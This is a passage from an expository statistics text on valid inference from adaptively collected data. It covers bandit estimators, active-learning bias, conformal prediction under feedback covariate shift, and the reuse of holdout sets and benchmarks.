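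This requires A to have a non-zero propensity in every trial used. In the three-trial example, A cannot be chosen for the third trial if only B succeeded at first. The third trial's contribution is then always zero, although it should average 1/2. Over the four cases, the contribution averages 3/8. A's first result has an expected value of 1/2, so the average of the two is 7/16, and the weighting has removed none of the bias. UCB1 has the same problem, because its choices are deterministic and every propensity is 0 or 1.

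Suppose the algorithm instead gives the trailing option a 10% chance of the third trial. The weighted estimate is then unbiased, but its variance is large. If A trails, gets the trial and succeeds, the trial contributes 1/0.1 = 10 to the estimate of A's success rate. Averaged over the four cases, the variance of the third trial's contribution is 1.64, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary trial of A.

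Doubly robust estimators reduce the variance by starting from a prediction of A's mean. When A is chosen, they add the prediction error divided by the propensity. Otherwise, they use the prediction alone. The prediction must use only earlier data. If the propensities are known, the estimate is unbiased even when the prediction is poor, but a good prediction makes the errors smaller before division by the propensity magnifies them. In the example, a prediction of 1/2 reduces the variance from 1.64 to 0.94. The name comes from observational studies, where such an estimate can be right if either the propensities or the predictions are right.

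An unbiased estimate may still not be normally distributed. In the experiment with a 90:10 split in the second half, each weighted result from that half has a variance of about 1.1 if the option led at half-time and 10 if it trailed. The estimate is therefore, by chance, much more precise in some runs than in others, so its distribution over all runs has heavy tails.

Hadad and colleagues fix this by giving each doubly robust term a second weight, which in the simplest version is the square root of the propensity e. A term's variance is roughly proportional to 1/e, and weighting by √e multiplies the variance by e, so every term contributes roughly the same variance. The total variance no longer depends on which option happened to do well, and a central limit theorem for martingales gives the estimate a normal distribution in large samples. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is random,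 reintroduces a small bias that disappears as the experiment grows.

The theorem requires that the experimenter know the propensities, that outcomes not drift over time, and that the end of the experiment be fixed in advance. It also requires that either the predictions converge to the true mean or the propensities converge.

For their main choice of weights, Hadad and colleagues require A's propensity in trial t to fall more slowly than 1/t. Poor options therefore get more trials than they would under an algorithm with the lowest possible regret. With three options and a minimum propensity of t^(−0.7)/3, an option kept at the minimum throughout an experiment of 100,000 trials still gets about 34 of them. A more even split would give better estimates of poor options but higher regret.

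### Regression by batch and by weight

The experiments that Zhang and colleagues study change their propensities only between batches. Within a batch, every user has the same chance of each option, so once the past is fixed, the batch is an ordinary randomised experiment. Their method, batched least squares, takes advantage of this:

1. In each batch, compute the difference between the two options' sample means.
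2. Divide each difference by its standard error to get a z-score.
3. Add the z-scores and divide by the square root of the number of batches.

If the options are equal, the z-scores become independent standard normals as the batches grow, so the result becomes standard normal too. This holds even if the propensities never converge. The method needs large batches, equal noise for all users, and a minimum propensity that does not shrink too fast as the batches grow.

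The combined test loses some power because it weights every batch's z-score equally, although a batch with an uneven split gives less information about the difference. If one batch splits 50:50 and another of the same size splits 90:10, the test has the power that a pooled analysis would have with 76% of the data if the experimenter had fixed both splits in advance.

The method also protects against drift. Suppose both headlines get clicks from 50% of visitors in the first week and 70% in the second, and the algorithm moves from an equal split to 90:10. Pooling the two weeks gives a click rate of 62.9% for the favoured headline and 53.3% for the other. Timing alone causes this 9.5-point gap, and comparing the headlines within each week removes it.

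In simulations with batches of 25 and no drift, Zhang and colleagues found that batched least squares controlled false alarms better than adaptively weighted doubly robust estimates in experiments with fewer than about 300 observations. With more than 500, both methods worked, and the doubly robust estimates had slightly more power.

Many questions need a more complex model than a difference between means. For instance, a health researcher may want to use logistic regression to estimate how the effect of a phone reminder varies with age. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) extends the weighting idea to M-estimators, a broad class of methods that choose parameters by optimising a sum with one term per observation. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both M-estimators.

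The weight is the square root of an importance weight. The researcher fixes a reference policy in advance, such as choosing each of two options half the time, and weights each observation by √(0.5/e), where e is its propensity. An observation with propensity 0.1 gets a weight of 2.24, and one with propensity 0.9 gets 0.75. The formula uses a square root because variance depends on the squared weight. An option's contribution to the variance is proportional to its propensity times its squared weight, and both 0.1 × 5 and 0.9 × 0.556 equal 0.5. The variance therefore matches the reference policy's, whatever propensities the algorithm used.

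The main theorem requires propensities to stay above a fixed minimum and the model to be correct. If a straight line is fitted to a curved relation, for example, the best-fitting line depends on which observations the algorithm collected, so there is no single correct value for the confidence interval to cover.

In their simulations, the confidence regions from unweighted regression clearly under-covered, and coverage did not improve as the experiment grew. Weighted regression covered reliably with regions of similar size. Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright (2025) develop a related method in *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* for cases in which the outcome also depends on many background variables in an unknown way. The method again requires the algorithm's propensities to be known, and it uses one part of the data to estimate the influence of those variables.

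### Intervals that hold at every stopping time

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size, fixed in advance. If an experimenter computes one at five evenly spaced points during data collection, at least one of the five will miss the true value about 14% of the time. If the checks continue indefinitely, an interval will eventually miss. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, constructed so that the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%.

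One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and, before each trial, stakes half their current money on A succeeding, at odds that are fair if A's success rate is 1/2. Each success multiplies the money by 1.5, and each failure halves it. If the rate is 1/2, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, because its expected value after the next trial equals its present value. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore reject a rate of 1/2 as soon as the gambler has £20, without having planned when to stop.

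Eight successes in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. A one-sided test with exactly five planned trials would need only five successes. The extra three are needed so that the experimenter can stop at any time. The experimenter can repeat the calculation for every possible rate, with bets in both directions, and the rates that can't yet be rejected form the confidence sequence. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists betting methods among the general tools for inference that remains valid at any time.

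Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, explain why these intervals also work for bandits. A's results, listed in order and including those the experiment never reaches, are i.i.d. The algorithm influences only how far down the list the experiment gets, so an interval that is valid at every length is valid at whatever length the experiment reaches. The experimenter does not need to know the propensities, and the algorithm can be deterministic, as UCB1 is. To estimate the difference between two options, the experimenter can combine their intervals.

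These methods do require some knowledge of the outcomes, such as their range or a limit on how extreme the noise can be. They also give wide intervals. One bound from the bandit literature, which Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, gives an option with N trials a half-width of

σ × √[ (1+N)/N² × (1 + 2 ln(2√(1+N)/δ)) ],

where δ is the permitted failure rate for two options together at all times. With σ = 1, N = 500 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.171. The ordinary interval's is 0.088. Matching that precision would take roughly four times as many trials. In their simulations, tests based on this bound had very low power.

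Bibaut and Kallus point out that the extra width of a confidence sequence isn't always wasteful. Protecting against every possible stopping rule is excessive if the experimenter uses just one of them. But stopping as soon as the sequence excludes zero is the worst case the method guards against, so under that rule a well-calibrated sequence is little wider than it needs to be.

Another approach is to simulate the whole experiment many times for each possible pair of success rates, using the same algorithm, and keep the pairs for which the real result would not be unusual. This doesn't need normality or validity at every time, and it works for small experiments and deterministic algorithms. However, the analyst must know the algorithm exactly, and the number of simulations grows quickly with the number of options.

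### Coverage against width

Hadad and colleagues compared several of these methods in simulations with three options and up to 100,000 trials, repeating each experiment 100,000 times. They used a version of Thompson sampling with the minimum propensity described earlier. The options' true means were all equal in one setting, 0.1 apart in another and 0.5 apart in a third.

Normal confidence intervals around the plain sample mean contained the true mean far less often than they should have when the options were equal or nearly equal. The bias in the worst option's sample mean was largest when the gaps between options were 0.1, because the algorithm typically sampled that option for a while and then dropped it after a run of bad results. When the gaps were 0.5, the algorithm dropped it almost at once, before the results had much influence on how often it was sampled.

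Doubly robust estimates without the second weight were unbiased, but their intervals were very wide. Adaptive weights gave roughly correct coverage with much narrower intervals, even for an option with only about 50 observations. Confidence sequences contained the true value more often than necessary and were often wider than the adaptively weighted intervals.

Despite its bias, the sample mean often had the smallest average error as a point estimate, especially when the options differed clearly. An experimenter who needs only a point estimate may therefore prefer it. For an interval, adaptive weighting suits an experiment with recorded propensities and a fixed end. A confidence sequence suits an experiment that uses a deterministic algorithm or has no fixed end.

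All these methods estimate a quantity that does not depend on the algorithm, such as A's success rate. A company may instead want to know the average reward the bandit algorithm would earn if it ran again. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) fits a simulator to the data, runs the algorithm inside it, and accounts for uncertainty about the simulator in the confidence interval. The resulting intervals are valid in large samples.

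### Training a model on chosen points

Active learning similarly biases the estimate of a model's loss. Training usually means finding the model with the lowest average loss on the labelled points. If an algorithm chose those points because they looked difficult, their average loss no longer estimates the loss over the whole pool of available points.

Suppose a pool contains three photographs, and a model's losses on them would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.3. The algorithm can label only two of them. It picks the photograph with the highest loss first with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, then picks again from the remaining two in the same proportions. The expected average loss on the labelled photographs is 0.3375, which is 12.5% too high.

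Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. If the pool has N points and the algorithm labels M of them without repeats, the m-th labelled point gets the weight

1 + (N−M)/(N−m) × [1/((N−m+1)q) − 1],

where q is the propensity of that choice. A random choice has q = 1/(N−m+1), which makes the weight exactly 1. In the example, the hardest photograph gets a weight of 5/6 if the algorithm picks it first, and either of the others gets 7/6. With these and the corresponding weights for the second pick, the expected weighted loss is 0.3. Every remaining point must have some chance of selection, so the weights don't work for an algorithm that always labels the point it ranks highest.

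Removing the bias from the loss does not always produce a better model. Suppose the true label is the square of the input, the pool contains equal numbers of points at 0, 1 and 2, and the model is a straight line. The best line for this pool has a mean squared error of 0.222. Extreme inputs are the most informative about a line's slope, so the algorithm might take 45% of its labels at 0, 45% at 2 and only 10% at 1. As the number of labels grows, the unweighted fit approaches a line with an error of 0.277. The weighted fit approaches the best line, but weighting reduces the effective sample size to 62% of the number of labels. If the true relation were a straight line, both fits would converge to it, and with equal noise everywhere the weights would only make the fit less precise.

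Farquhar and colleagues found that their weights improved a linear regression that was too simple for its data. For neural networks, removing the bias brought little benefit and sometimes reduced accuracy. A flexible model trained on a few points overfits, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. Choosing difficult points raises the training loss and partly offsets this bias, so correcting only for the choice of points can leave a larger total error. A network that fits every label perfectly also has zero training loss however the points are weighted, so the weighting has little influence on which model the training finds.

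## How can prediction sets keep their coverage when the model picks the test points?

A laboratory may want to predict the brightness of a fluorescent protein it has designed before paying to make it. Conformal prediction gives an interval for such a prediction, but it assumes that the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the old errors. This assumption fails if a model picked the protein based on the old measurements. Fannjiang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the laboratory can still work out the probability of each rank, because it knows the rule that picked the protein.

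### Swapping the test point into the training data

The method builds on full conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration set. For each possible label, the analyst adds the new input with that label to the data, as if the laboratory had measured it, and gives every point a score. A typical score is the point's prediction error under a model trained on all the other points. If the new point's score is unusually large, the analyst rejects the label. The remaining labels form the prediction set.

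With exchangeable data, every point counts equally in this comparison. Under feedback covariate shift, the points need weights, which the analyst finds in three steps:

1. Swap a training point with the test point, so that the test point joins the training data and the training point leaves.
2. Work out which input distribution the swapped training data would have produced.
3. Take the probability of the removed point's input under that distribution, and divide it by the input's probability in the original training distribution.

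In symbols, let p(x) be the probability of input x in training, and let q(x; D) be the probability that the laboratory's rule picks x after seeing the data D. For a candidate label y, the weight of training point i is proportional to

q(Xᵢ; Dᵢ) / p(Xᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the training data with point i replaced by the test input and the label y. The test point's weight is proportional to q(X; D) / p(X), where X is the test input and D is the actual training data. The n+1 weights are then rescaled to sum to 1.

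Suppose a laboratory can test two inputs, A and B, which are equally likely in training. Its four results are (A, 1), (A, 0), (B, 0) and (B, 0), where 1 means success. It picks the next input with probability proportional to 4 to the power of that input's mean label. The mean is 1/2 for A and 0 for B, so A is twice as likely to be picked as B. The laboratory picks A, and the analyst considers the candidate label 1.

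| Point | Training data if this point were the test point | Probability of picking its input | Weight | Ordinary covariate-shift weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, 1) | (A, 1), (A, 0), (B, 0), (B, 0) | 0.667 | 0.247 | 0.25 |
| (A, 0) | (A, 1), (A, 1), (B, 0), (B, 0) | 0.800 | 0.296 | 0.25 |
| (B, 0) | (A, 1), (A, 1), (A, 0), (B, 0) | 0.284 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| (B, 0) | (A, 1), (A, 1), (A, 0), (B, 0) | 0.284 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
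| Test point (A, 1) | (A, 1), (A, 0), (B, 0), (B, 0) | 0.667 | 0.247 | 0.25 |

In the third row, for example, A would have appeared three times with a mean of 2/3, so the probability of picking B would have been 1/(1 + 4^(2/3)), or 0.284. Both inputs have the same probability in training, so each weight is the entry in the middle column divided by the column's total.

The ordinary weights use only the distribution that the actual data produced, which is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The new weights differ most from them for (A, 0), because if that failure had been the test point, the training data would have contained two successes for A and no failures, and the rule would have given A a higher probability. The new weights also depend on the candidate label, unlike the ordinary weights. For the candidate label 0, the new weights are 0.192, 0.256, 0.148, 0.148 and 0.256.

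To check the candidate label 1, we assign it to the test point and score each of the five points by the distance between its label and the mean label of the other points with the same input. The test point and (A, 1) both score 0.5, (A, 0) scores 1, and the two B points score 0. The points that score at least as high as the test point, including the test point itself, have 79% of the weight. A 90% set excludes a label only if this share is 10% or less, so the label 1 stays in the set. Four results are too few to exclude any label here, because the test point always counts toward this share and has about a quarter of the weight by itself.

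### Why the weights are right

Imagine someone handing over the five points in a bag, without revealing which came last. For a given point to have been last, the other four must have been the training data, and the rule must have picked the point's input after seeing those four. The probability of this is the product of three things:

- the training probabilities of the other four inputs
- the probability that the rule picks the last input
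- the probabilities of all five labels given their inputs

The third factor is the same whichever point came last, because feedback covariate shift leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. The first factor is the product of all five training probabilities divided by the last input's training probability. That product is also the same whichever point came last, so only the ratio q/p from the formula varies. Each weight is therefore the probability that its point came last, given the contents of the bag. In the example, (A, 0) came last with probability 29.6%.

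When the candidate is the true label, the real test point is thus a random draw from the bag with these probabilities. The analyst would reject the candidate if that point's score were among the highest, and the chance of this is at most 10%. This limit holds for every possible bag, so it also holds on average.

Fannjiang and colleagues prove in this way that coverage is at least 1−α for any prediction model and any number of training points. The analyst doesn't need to know how labels depend on inputs, because that dependence cancels out of the calculation. The rule for choosing test inputs must ignore the order of the training data and never pick an input that had no chance of appearing in training.

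### Intervals for designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on the library of 8,192 fluorescent proteins, where they could check every interval against measured brightness. In each trial they trained a linear model on 96, 192 or 384 randomly chosen variants, picked one new variant by the exponential rule described earlier, and computed a 90% interval for its brightness. A larger λ makes the rule favour predicted brightness more strongly. They ran 2,000 trials for each setting, with λ between 0 and 6.

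For brightness at a blue wavelength, coverage stayed close to the target, peaking at 92.4% with 96 training points and λ = 6. The theorem sets no upper limit on coverage, so the intervals could have been much wider than necessary.

The intervals widened as λ rose and the designs became bolder. With 96 training points and λ of 4 or more, or with 192 points and λ = 6, many intervals spanned the library's entire range of brightness. Such an interval is correct but doesn't help the laboratory decide whether to make the protein.

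How far λ could usefully be raised depended on the property. For red brightness, raising λ above 2 widened the intervals so much that they became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of one of the two parent proteins. The average prediction kept rising, so a laboratory looking only at predictions would have seen no reason to stop raising λ. For blue brightness, the intervals were still becoming more likely to lie entirely above that parent's brightness at λ = 6.

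Ordinary covariate-shift weights do not guarantee coverage in this setting, but here they usually gave wider intervals and higher coverage than the correct weights. The two kinds of weight come from training sets that differ in one point, so they are similar if replacing one point barely changes the rule's choices. They were closest with more training data, smaller λ, simpler models and stronger regularisation, which keeps a model's coefficients small. In such cases, an analyst could use the ordinary weights as an approximation to save computation, though nothing guarantees that the intervals will be wide enough.

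An approximation that takes less compute is attractive because full conformal prediction can require a new model for every combination of swapped point and candidate label. With 384 training points and the grid of about 110 brightness values used in these experiments, that would be more than 42,000 models. But for linear models like the one in the experiments, 385 fits are enough because each prediction is a linear function of the candidate label.

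### Data splitting

A laboratory with plenty of data can avoid the swaps by keeping some of the data out of training and using them only for calibration. Swapping one of these calibration points with the test point wouldn't change the design distribution, so the ordinary covariate-shift weights are exactly right. The laboratory trains only one model, but it can't use the calibration points to improve that model.

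Fannjiang and colleagues used data splitting on adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in gene therapy. Most random changes to the virus's protein shell leave it unable to package its genetic cargo. From packaging data on about 8.6 million variants, they held out a million, trained a neural network on the rest, and used it to design distributions of variants that should package well. They ran 500 trials for each of seven values of λ, with 10,000 calibration points per trial.

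Coverage was very close to 90% throughout. Almost none of the sets were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7, the most aggressive setting. Fannjiang and colleagues concluded that λ = 4 or 5 gave a reasonable balance between predicted quality and certainty.

A 90% prediction set can be infinite only if the test point has more than 10% of the total importance weight, which leaves the calibration points with less than 90%, too little to set a finite limit. These weights average 1 over the training distribution, so 10,000 calibration points have a total weight of about 10,000. A design reaches 10% of the total if it is about 1,100 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. A lower ratio can be enough when designs move far from the training data, because a few very rare variants then account for much of the average weight. Most calibration sets contain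 none of these variants, so their total weight is below 10,000.

### What happens after the first round?

The weights above no longer apply in the second round, because the training data then include a protein that the first model picked and are no longer i.i.d. Moving a point from the initial data to the end of the sequence would also have changed the data used to train the first model, and therefore which protein it was likely to pick.

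Prinster and colleagues extended the bag argument to this case in 2024. Given any set of points, the probability that a particular one came last is the total probability of the orders in which it is last, divided by the total probability of all orders. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, without assuming any kind of exchangeability. Conformal prediction that weights the points by these probabilities therefore guarantees coverage for any joint distribution of the data that has a probability density or mass function.

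The theorem has limited practical use because the analyst must be able to calculate the probability of each order. An analyst who knew the full joint distribution could calculate the new label's distribution directly and would not need conformal prediction. The theorem is useful when the unknown part of each order's probability is the same for every order and therefore cancels. In multistep feedback covariate shift, the relation between input and label cancels, leaving only the probabilities of the laboratory's choices.

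Coverage can also be trivial. If every data point carries a time stamp, only one order of the points is possible, so the test point has a weight of 1 and the prediction set includes every label.

Computation is another obstacle, because even twenty points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Under feedback covariate shift, the initial points are interchangeable, which greatly reduces the number of terms if the model also ignores the order of its training data. With 32 initial points, the fifth round has 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37 terms, or about 52 million. This is still too many to calculate for every prediction, and the number grows quickly with each round.

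Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the most recent choices. Keeping two factors in the fifth round reduces the number of terms to 36 × 37, or 1,332. The theorem applies only to the exact weights, so whether the shortcut preserves coverage has to be tested by experiment.

### Tests over several rounds

The first experiments used the same protein library. Starting with 32 random variants, the algorithm chose one protein per round for five rounds, with λ = 8 and a linear model. Over 1,000 repetitions, the multistep method, with weights based on the last two choices, kept coverage above the target in every round for both red and blue brightness. Unweighted conformal prediction fell below the target, and the one-step method did so in rounds two to four. The multistep intervals were wider than the one-step intervals in those three rounds and about as wide in the other two.

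The second set of experiments used a small neural network and data splitting, with 32 points for training and 32 for calibration. Weights based on the last three or four choices maintained coverage for ten rounds, though some intervals were infinite. The results for three and four were almost the same, which suggests that older choices add little, at least over ten rounds.

For active learning, Prinster and colleagues used an algorithm that favours inputs where the model's predictions are most uncertain. They ran 70 rounds on four datasets, including aerofoil noise and medical spending, with 350 repetitions. The multistep method, which bases its weights on the last three choices, maintained target coverage on all four datasets. The unweighted and one-step methods lost coverage, as did adaptive conformal inference, which widens or narrows its intervals in response to recent misses. The multistep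 intervals became narrower in later rounds as more data arrived.

The algorithm's choice probabilities were known exactly in these tests, which gave the method an advantage. The tests are still a demanding check of the shortcut, because over 70 rounds it leaves many older choices out of the calculation.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster approximation by treating all the earlier choice rules as a single mixture. Each point's weight is its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the mixture, and the computation grows only linearly with the amount of data. This again replaces the exact weights with an estimate.

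### Limiting the choices to keep the intervals finite

A laboratory can prevent infinite intervals by limiting how strongly its design rule can favor any input. Prinster and colleagues set this limit so that, for 90% coverage, no possible test point has more than one ninth of the calibration points' total weight. The test point then has at most 10% of the combined weight.

In the active-learning experiments, the cap removed all infinite intervals without reducing coverage. It sometimes slowed learning at first because the algorithm could not immediately choose the most unfamiliar inputs. The cap rose as data accumulated, and on most of the datasets the model's final accuracy was similar with and without it.

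The choice of test point needs some randomness. Suppose a laboratory always makes the variant with the highest predicted brightness out of 8,192. A training point then has a positive weight only if its variant would have ranked first after the training point and test point were swapped. Usually none would, so the test point has all the weight and the prediction set contains every possible label. Choosing at random among the top few hundred variants instead would give more training points a positive weight.

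### Weights that are not known exactly

Protein laboratories can calculate the weights unusually easily, because they often create the initial library by making random changes with known probabilities, and they write the design rule themselves. Some design procedures have no explicit formula, such as those that start from a random protein and improve it step by step. But as Fannjiang and colleagues point out, the laboratory can run such a procedure on a computer as often as it likes and estimate the distribution from the results.

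Estimation is easiest after data splitting, because there is only one new distribution. Kernel mean matching, for example, weights the calibration inputs so that they resemble the test inputs on average. *KMM-CP* (2026) applies it to conformal prediction under ordinary covariate shift. Estimation is harder for full conformal prediction, because every swap and candidate label gives a different distribution.

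Errors in the weights cause errors in coverage. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar calibration points should each get half the total weight, but the analyst gives the unfamiliar ones only a quarter. If a threshold covers 98% of familiar points and 66% of unfamiliar ones, the analyst will estimate coverage at 90% when it is actually 82%.

A lender or a police force may be unable to reconstruct the probabilities. No one records the probability of a loan officer's decision, and who applies next year depends on much more than the lender's model. The relation between input and label may also change, and then it no longer cancels.

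### An average over laboratories

As in ordinary conformal prediction, the 90% is an average, so coverage may be lower for the boldest designs or for a particular calibration set. Weighting makes coverage vary more between calibration sets. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration points, about one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 88%. If unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to 50, about one in twenty gives coverage below roughly 83%, assuming the weights are unrelated to the errors. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses coverage for a particular calibration set when the shift involves no feedback.

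The guarantee applies to each round separately. With 90% coverage, the expected number of misses in 70 rounds is at most seven. But the rounds share data, so the misses can cluster. The guarantee would still hold if nine laboratories in ten got all 70 intervals right and the tenth got all 70 wrong.

The guarantee also requires the laboratory to fix its design rule without looking at the prediction sets. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend comparing the sets for several values of λ and choosing an acceptable one. But Prinster and colleagues (2026) warn that using prediction sets to select a policy makes the policy depend on the data in a way the weights don't account for, which voids the guarantee.

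### Bounding the loss of coverage when the shift is unknown

If the weights can't be calculated, an analyst may still be able to argue that the shift is small. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound on how much coverage conformal prediction can lose. The analyst gives each training point a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and gives the test point a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

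1 − α − (Σ wᵢ dᵢ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes when training point i and the test point trade places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The bound holds for any joint distribution, and it applies to ordinary conformal prediction, where every weight is 1. If the data are exchangeable, all the distances are zero, so no coverage is lost, whatever fixed weights the analyst chose. Importance weights, by contrast, can reduce coverage if the analyst corrects for a shift that didn't happen.

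Suppose a lender has 100 independent calibration points from each of the past 12 months, and the economy is slowly changing. The distribution from k months ago is a distance of 0.01 × k from today's. Swapping two independent points whose distributions are a distance d apart changes the joint distribution by at most 2d − d². With equal weights, the bound guarantees about 78% coverage for a nominal 90% interval. If the weights halve with each month of age, the guarantee rises to about 86%, but the effective sample size falls from 1,200 to 300.

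Setting all the weights to zero would remove the loss of coverage but make every interval infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to recent data when the distribution may be drifting. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of unweighted intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

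The bound doesn't show whether coverage is too low or too high. If labels become noisier over time, the old errors are smaller than the new ones, so the intervals miss too often. If labels become less noisy, the intervals are wider than necessary.

For a feedback loop, the distances are harder to judge because the points are no longer independent. A swap may be easy to detect if later data depended on the point that moved. However, dependence alone does not reduce coverage. In the urn model of policing, the list of discoveries is exchangeable, so every distance is zero. A conformal set for the district of the next discovery would therefore keep its coverage, even if the list misrepresented where crime occurs.

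The bound becomes useless when the design rule strongly favors a small part of the library. Suppose a laboratory's rule puts 99% of its probability on variants that make up 1% of the library. The distance between the training and test inputs is then at least 0.98, and the bound on coverage falls below zero. A tighter version of the bound compares only the prediction errors, which helps if the model is about as accurate on the new variants as on the old ones. But the laboratory would need to know this in advance, and it is usually using the intervals to find out.

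Swap weights can correct for a large shift if the analyst knows the rule that caused it and the relation between input and label does not change, while fixed weights suit a small shift of unknown form, including one that changes how labels depend on inputs.

Neither approach provides labels for cases that nobody follows up. A system may have to choose between making a prediction and finding out the answer, so it never learns whether its predictions were right. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles this by requesting labels at an expected rate of T^(−1/3) over T rounds, or 10% of the time over 1,000 rounds and 1% over a million. The shortfall in expected coverage shrinks at the same rate, even if an adversary chooses the data.

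## Can the same data be used to choose a policy and to vouch for it?

If a laboratory chooses its design rule by comparing prediction sets, the guarantee on those sets no longer holds. Error rates and estimates of harm have the same problem. Estimates can be right on average for every candidate and still be too favourable for the candidate chosen because its estimate looked good.

If an analyst lists all the candidates before looking at the test data, a wider margin of error is enough to account for choosing among them. For 1,000 models and 1,000 test points, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.073 that holds for all the models at once, compared with 0.043 for a single model. But analysts usually look at one result before deciding what to try next, so the list depends on the test data.

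### A test set used twice

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst who used the same holdout set to choose a classifier and to test it. Each data point had 10,000 attributes, all random noise, and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst had 10,000 points for training and 10,000 in the holdout set, and kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in each. The classifier multiplied 500 of these attributes by the signs of their correlations, added them up, and predicted the label from the sign of the total. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

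The 63% accuracy comes from chance correlations. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation here, so about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck. Their average correlation with the label in the holdout set is about 0.015, and a classifier using one of them would be right on 50.6% of the holdout points. Combining all 500 raises this to about 63.3%. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 points is 1.4 percentage points, so the reported accuracy is off by almost ten times that margin. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the classifier.

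### Limiting what the test set reveals

One remedy is to give the analyst less information. Suppose the analyst learns only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a model's test accuracy exceeds 80%. After 66 answers there are at most 2⁶⁶ possible sequences of answers, and therefore at most 2⁶⁶ models that the analyst might test next. For any one model fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on 10,000 test points is off by more than 5 points is at most 2·exp(−50), or about 4 × 10⁻²². Multiplying this by 2⁶⁶ gives at most a 2.8% chance that the next test result is off by more than 5 points, however the analyst used the earlier answers.

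The number of possible records grows much more slowly if one of the two answers is rare. Suppose the analyst asks only whether a model's accuracy on the holdout set is close to its accuracy on the training set, and the answer is "no" at most five times in 1,000 questions. Then about 8 × 10¹² records are possible, fewer than 43 unrestricted yes-or-no answers could produce. Dwork and colleagues call this method SparseValidate. It lets an analyst check 1,000 models on one set of 10,000 points, but it doesn't provide a corrected accuracy for the models that fail.

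Thresholdout compares a model's training accuracy with its holdout accuracy. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy. Otherwise it returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, a strong form of stability. Replacing one data point can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number. This limits how closely the analyst's next choice can depend on the particular points in the holdout set. If the analyst runs two such procedures in a row, the combined factor is at most e^(2ε), even if the analyst used the first result to choose the second procedure. Under older definitions of stability, a sequence of steps that are each stable can be unstable as a whole.

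In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. When 20 attributes carried enough real signal for an accuracy of about 61%, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the simulation used less noise and a tighter threshold than the proof allows. With the proof's constants, a tolerance of 5 percentage points over 1,000 questions requires about 7 million holdout examples, even for the smallest possible budget.

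### Have researchers overfitted their benchmarks?

Image classification is a test of how much harm reuse does in practice, because researchers spent about a decade comparing models on the same few test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

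Chance can't explain such drops, since the margin of error for 10,000 new ImageNet images is about 1 point. Either researchers had tuned their models to the old images, or the new images were harder. Tuning should have made later models drop the most, because their developers had seen more results on the old test set. But AlexNet, a much earlier network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, more than the best ImageNet model, which fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of models hardly changed. On average, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

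Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to harder images. They recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new candidate images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a similar check on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with "lost digits" that almost no earlier research had used. Accuracy fell again, and the models that did better on the original test set also did better on the lost digits.

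The size of the drops is weaker evidence than the ranking, because it depends on the scale used to measure them. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, nearly tripling, while the weakest model's nearly doubled. Those increases could include some overfitting. But later models kept improving on new images, which they would not have done if researchers had mostly been fitting the old test set. Reuse seems to have distorted the reported accuracies much less than Dwork and colleagues' simulation might suggest, and small changes in how people collected the images mattered more.

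### Choosing a setting by its measured risk

Similar methods can choose how cautiously a system acts. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from coverage to other losses. The user sets a limit α on the expected loss and has a control that runs from cautious to bold. With n calibration cases and a largest possible loss of B, the method picks the boldest setting at which

(sum of the calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

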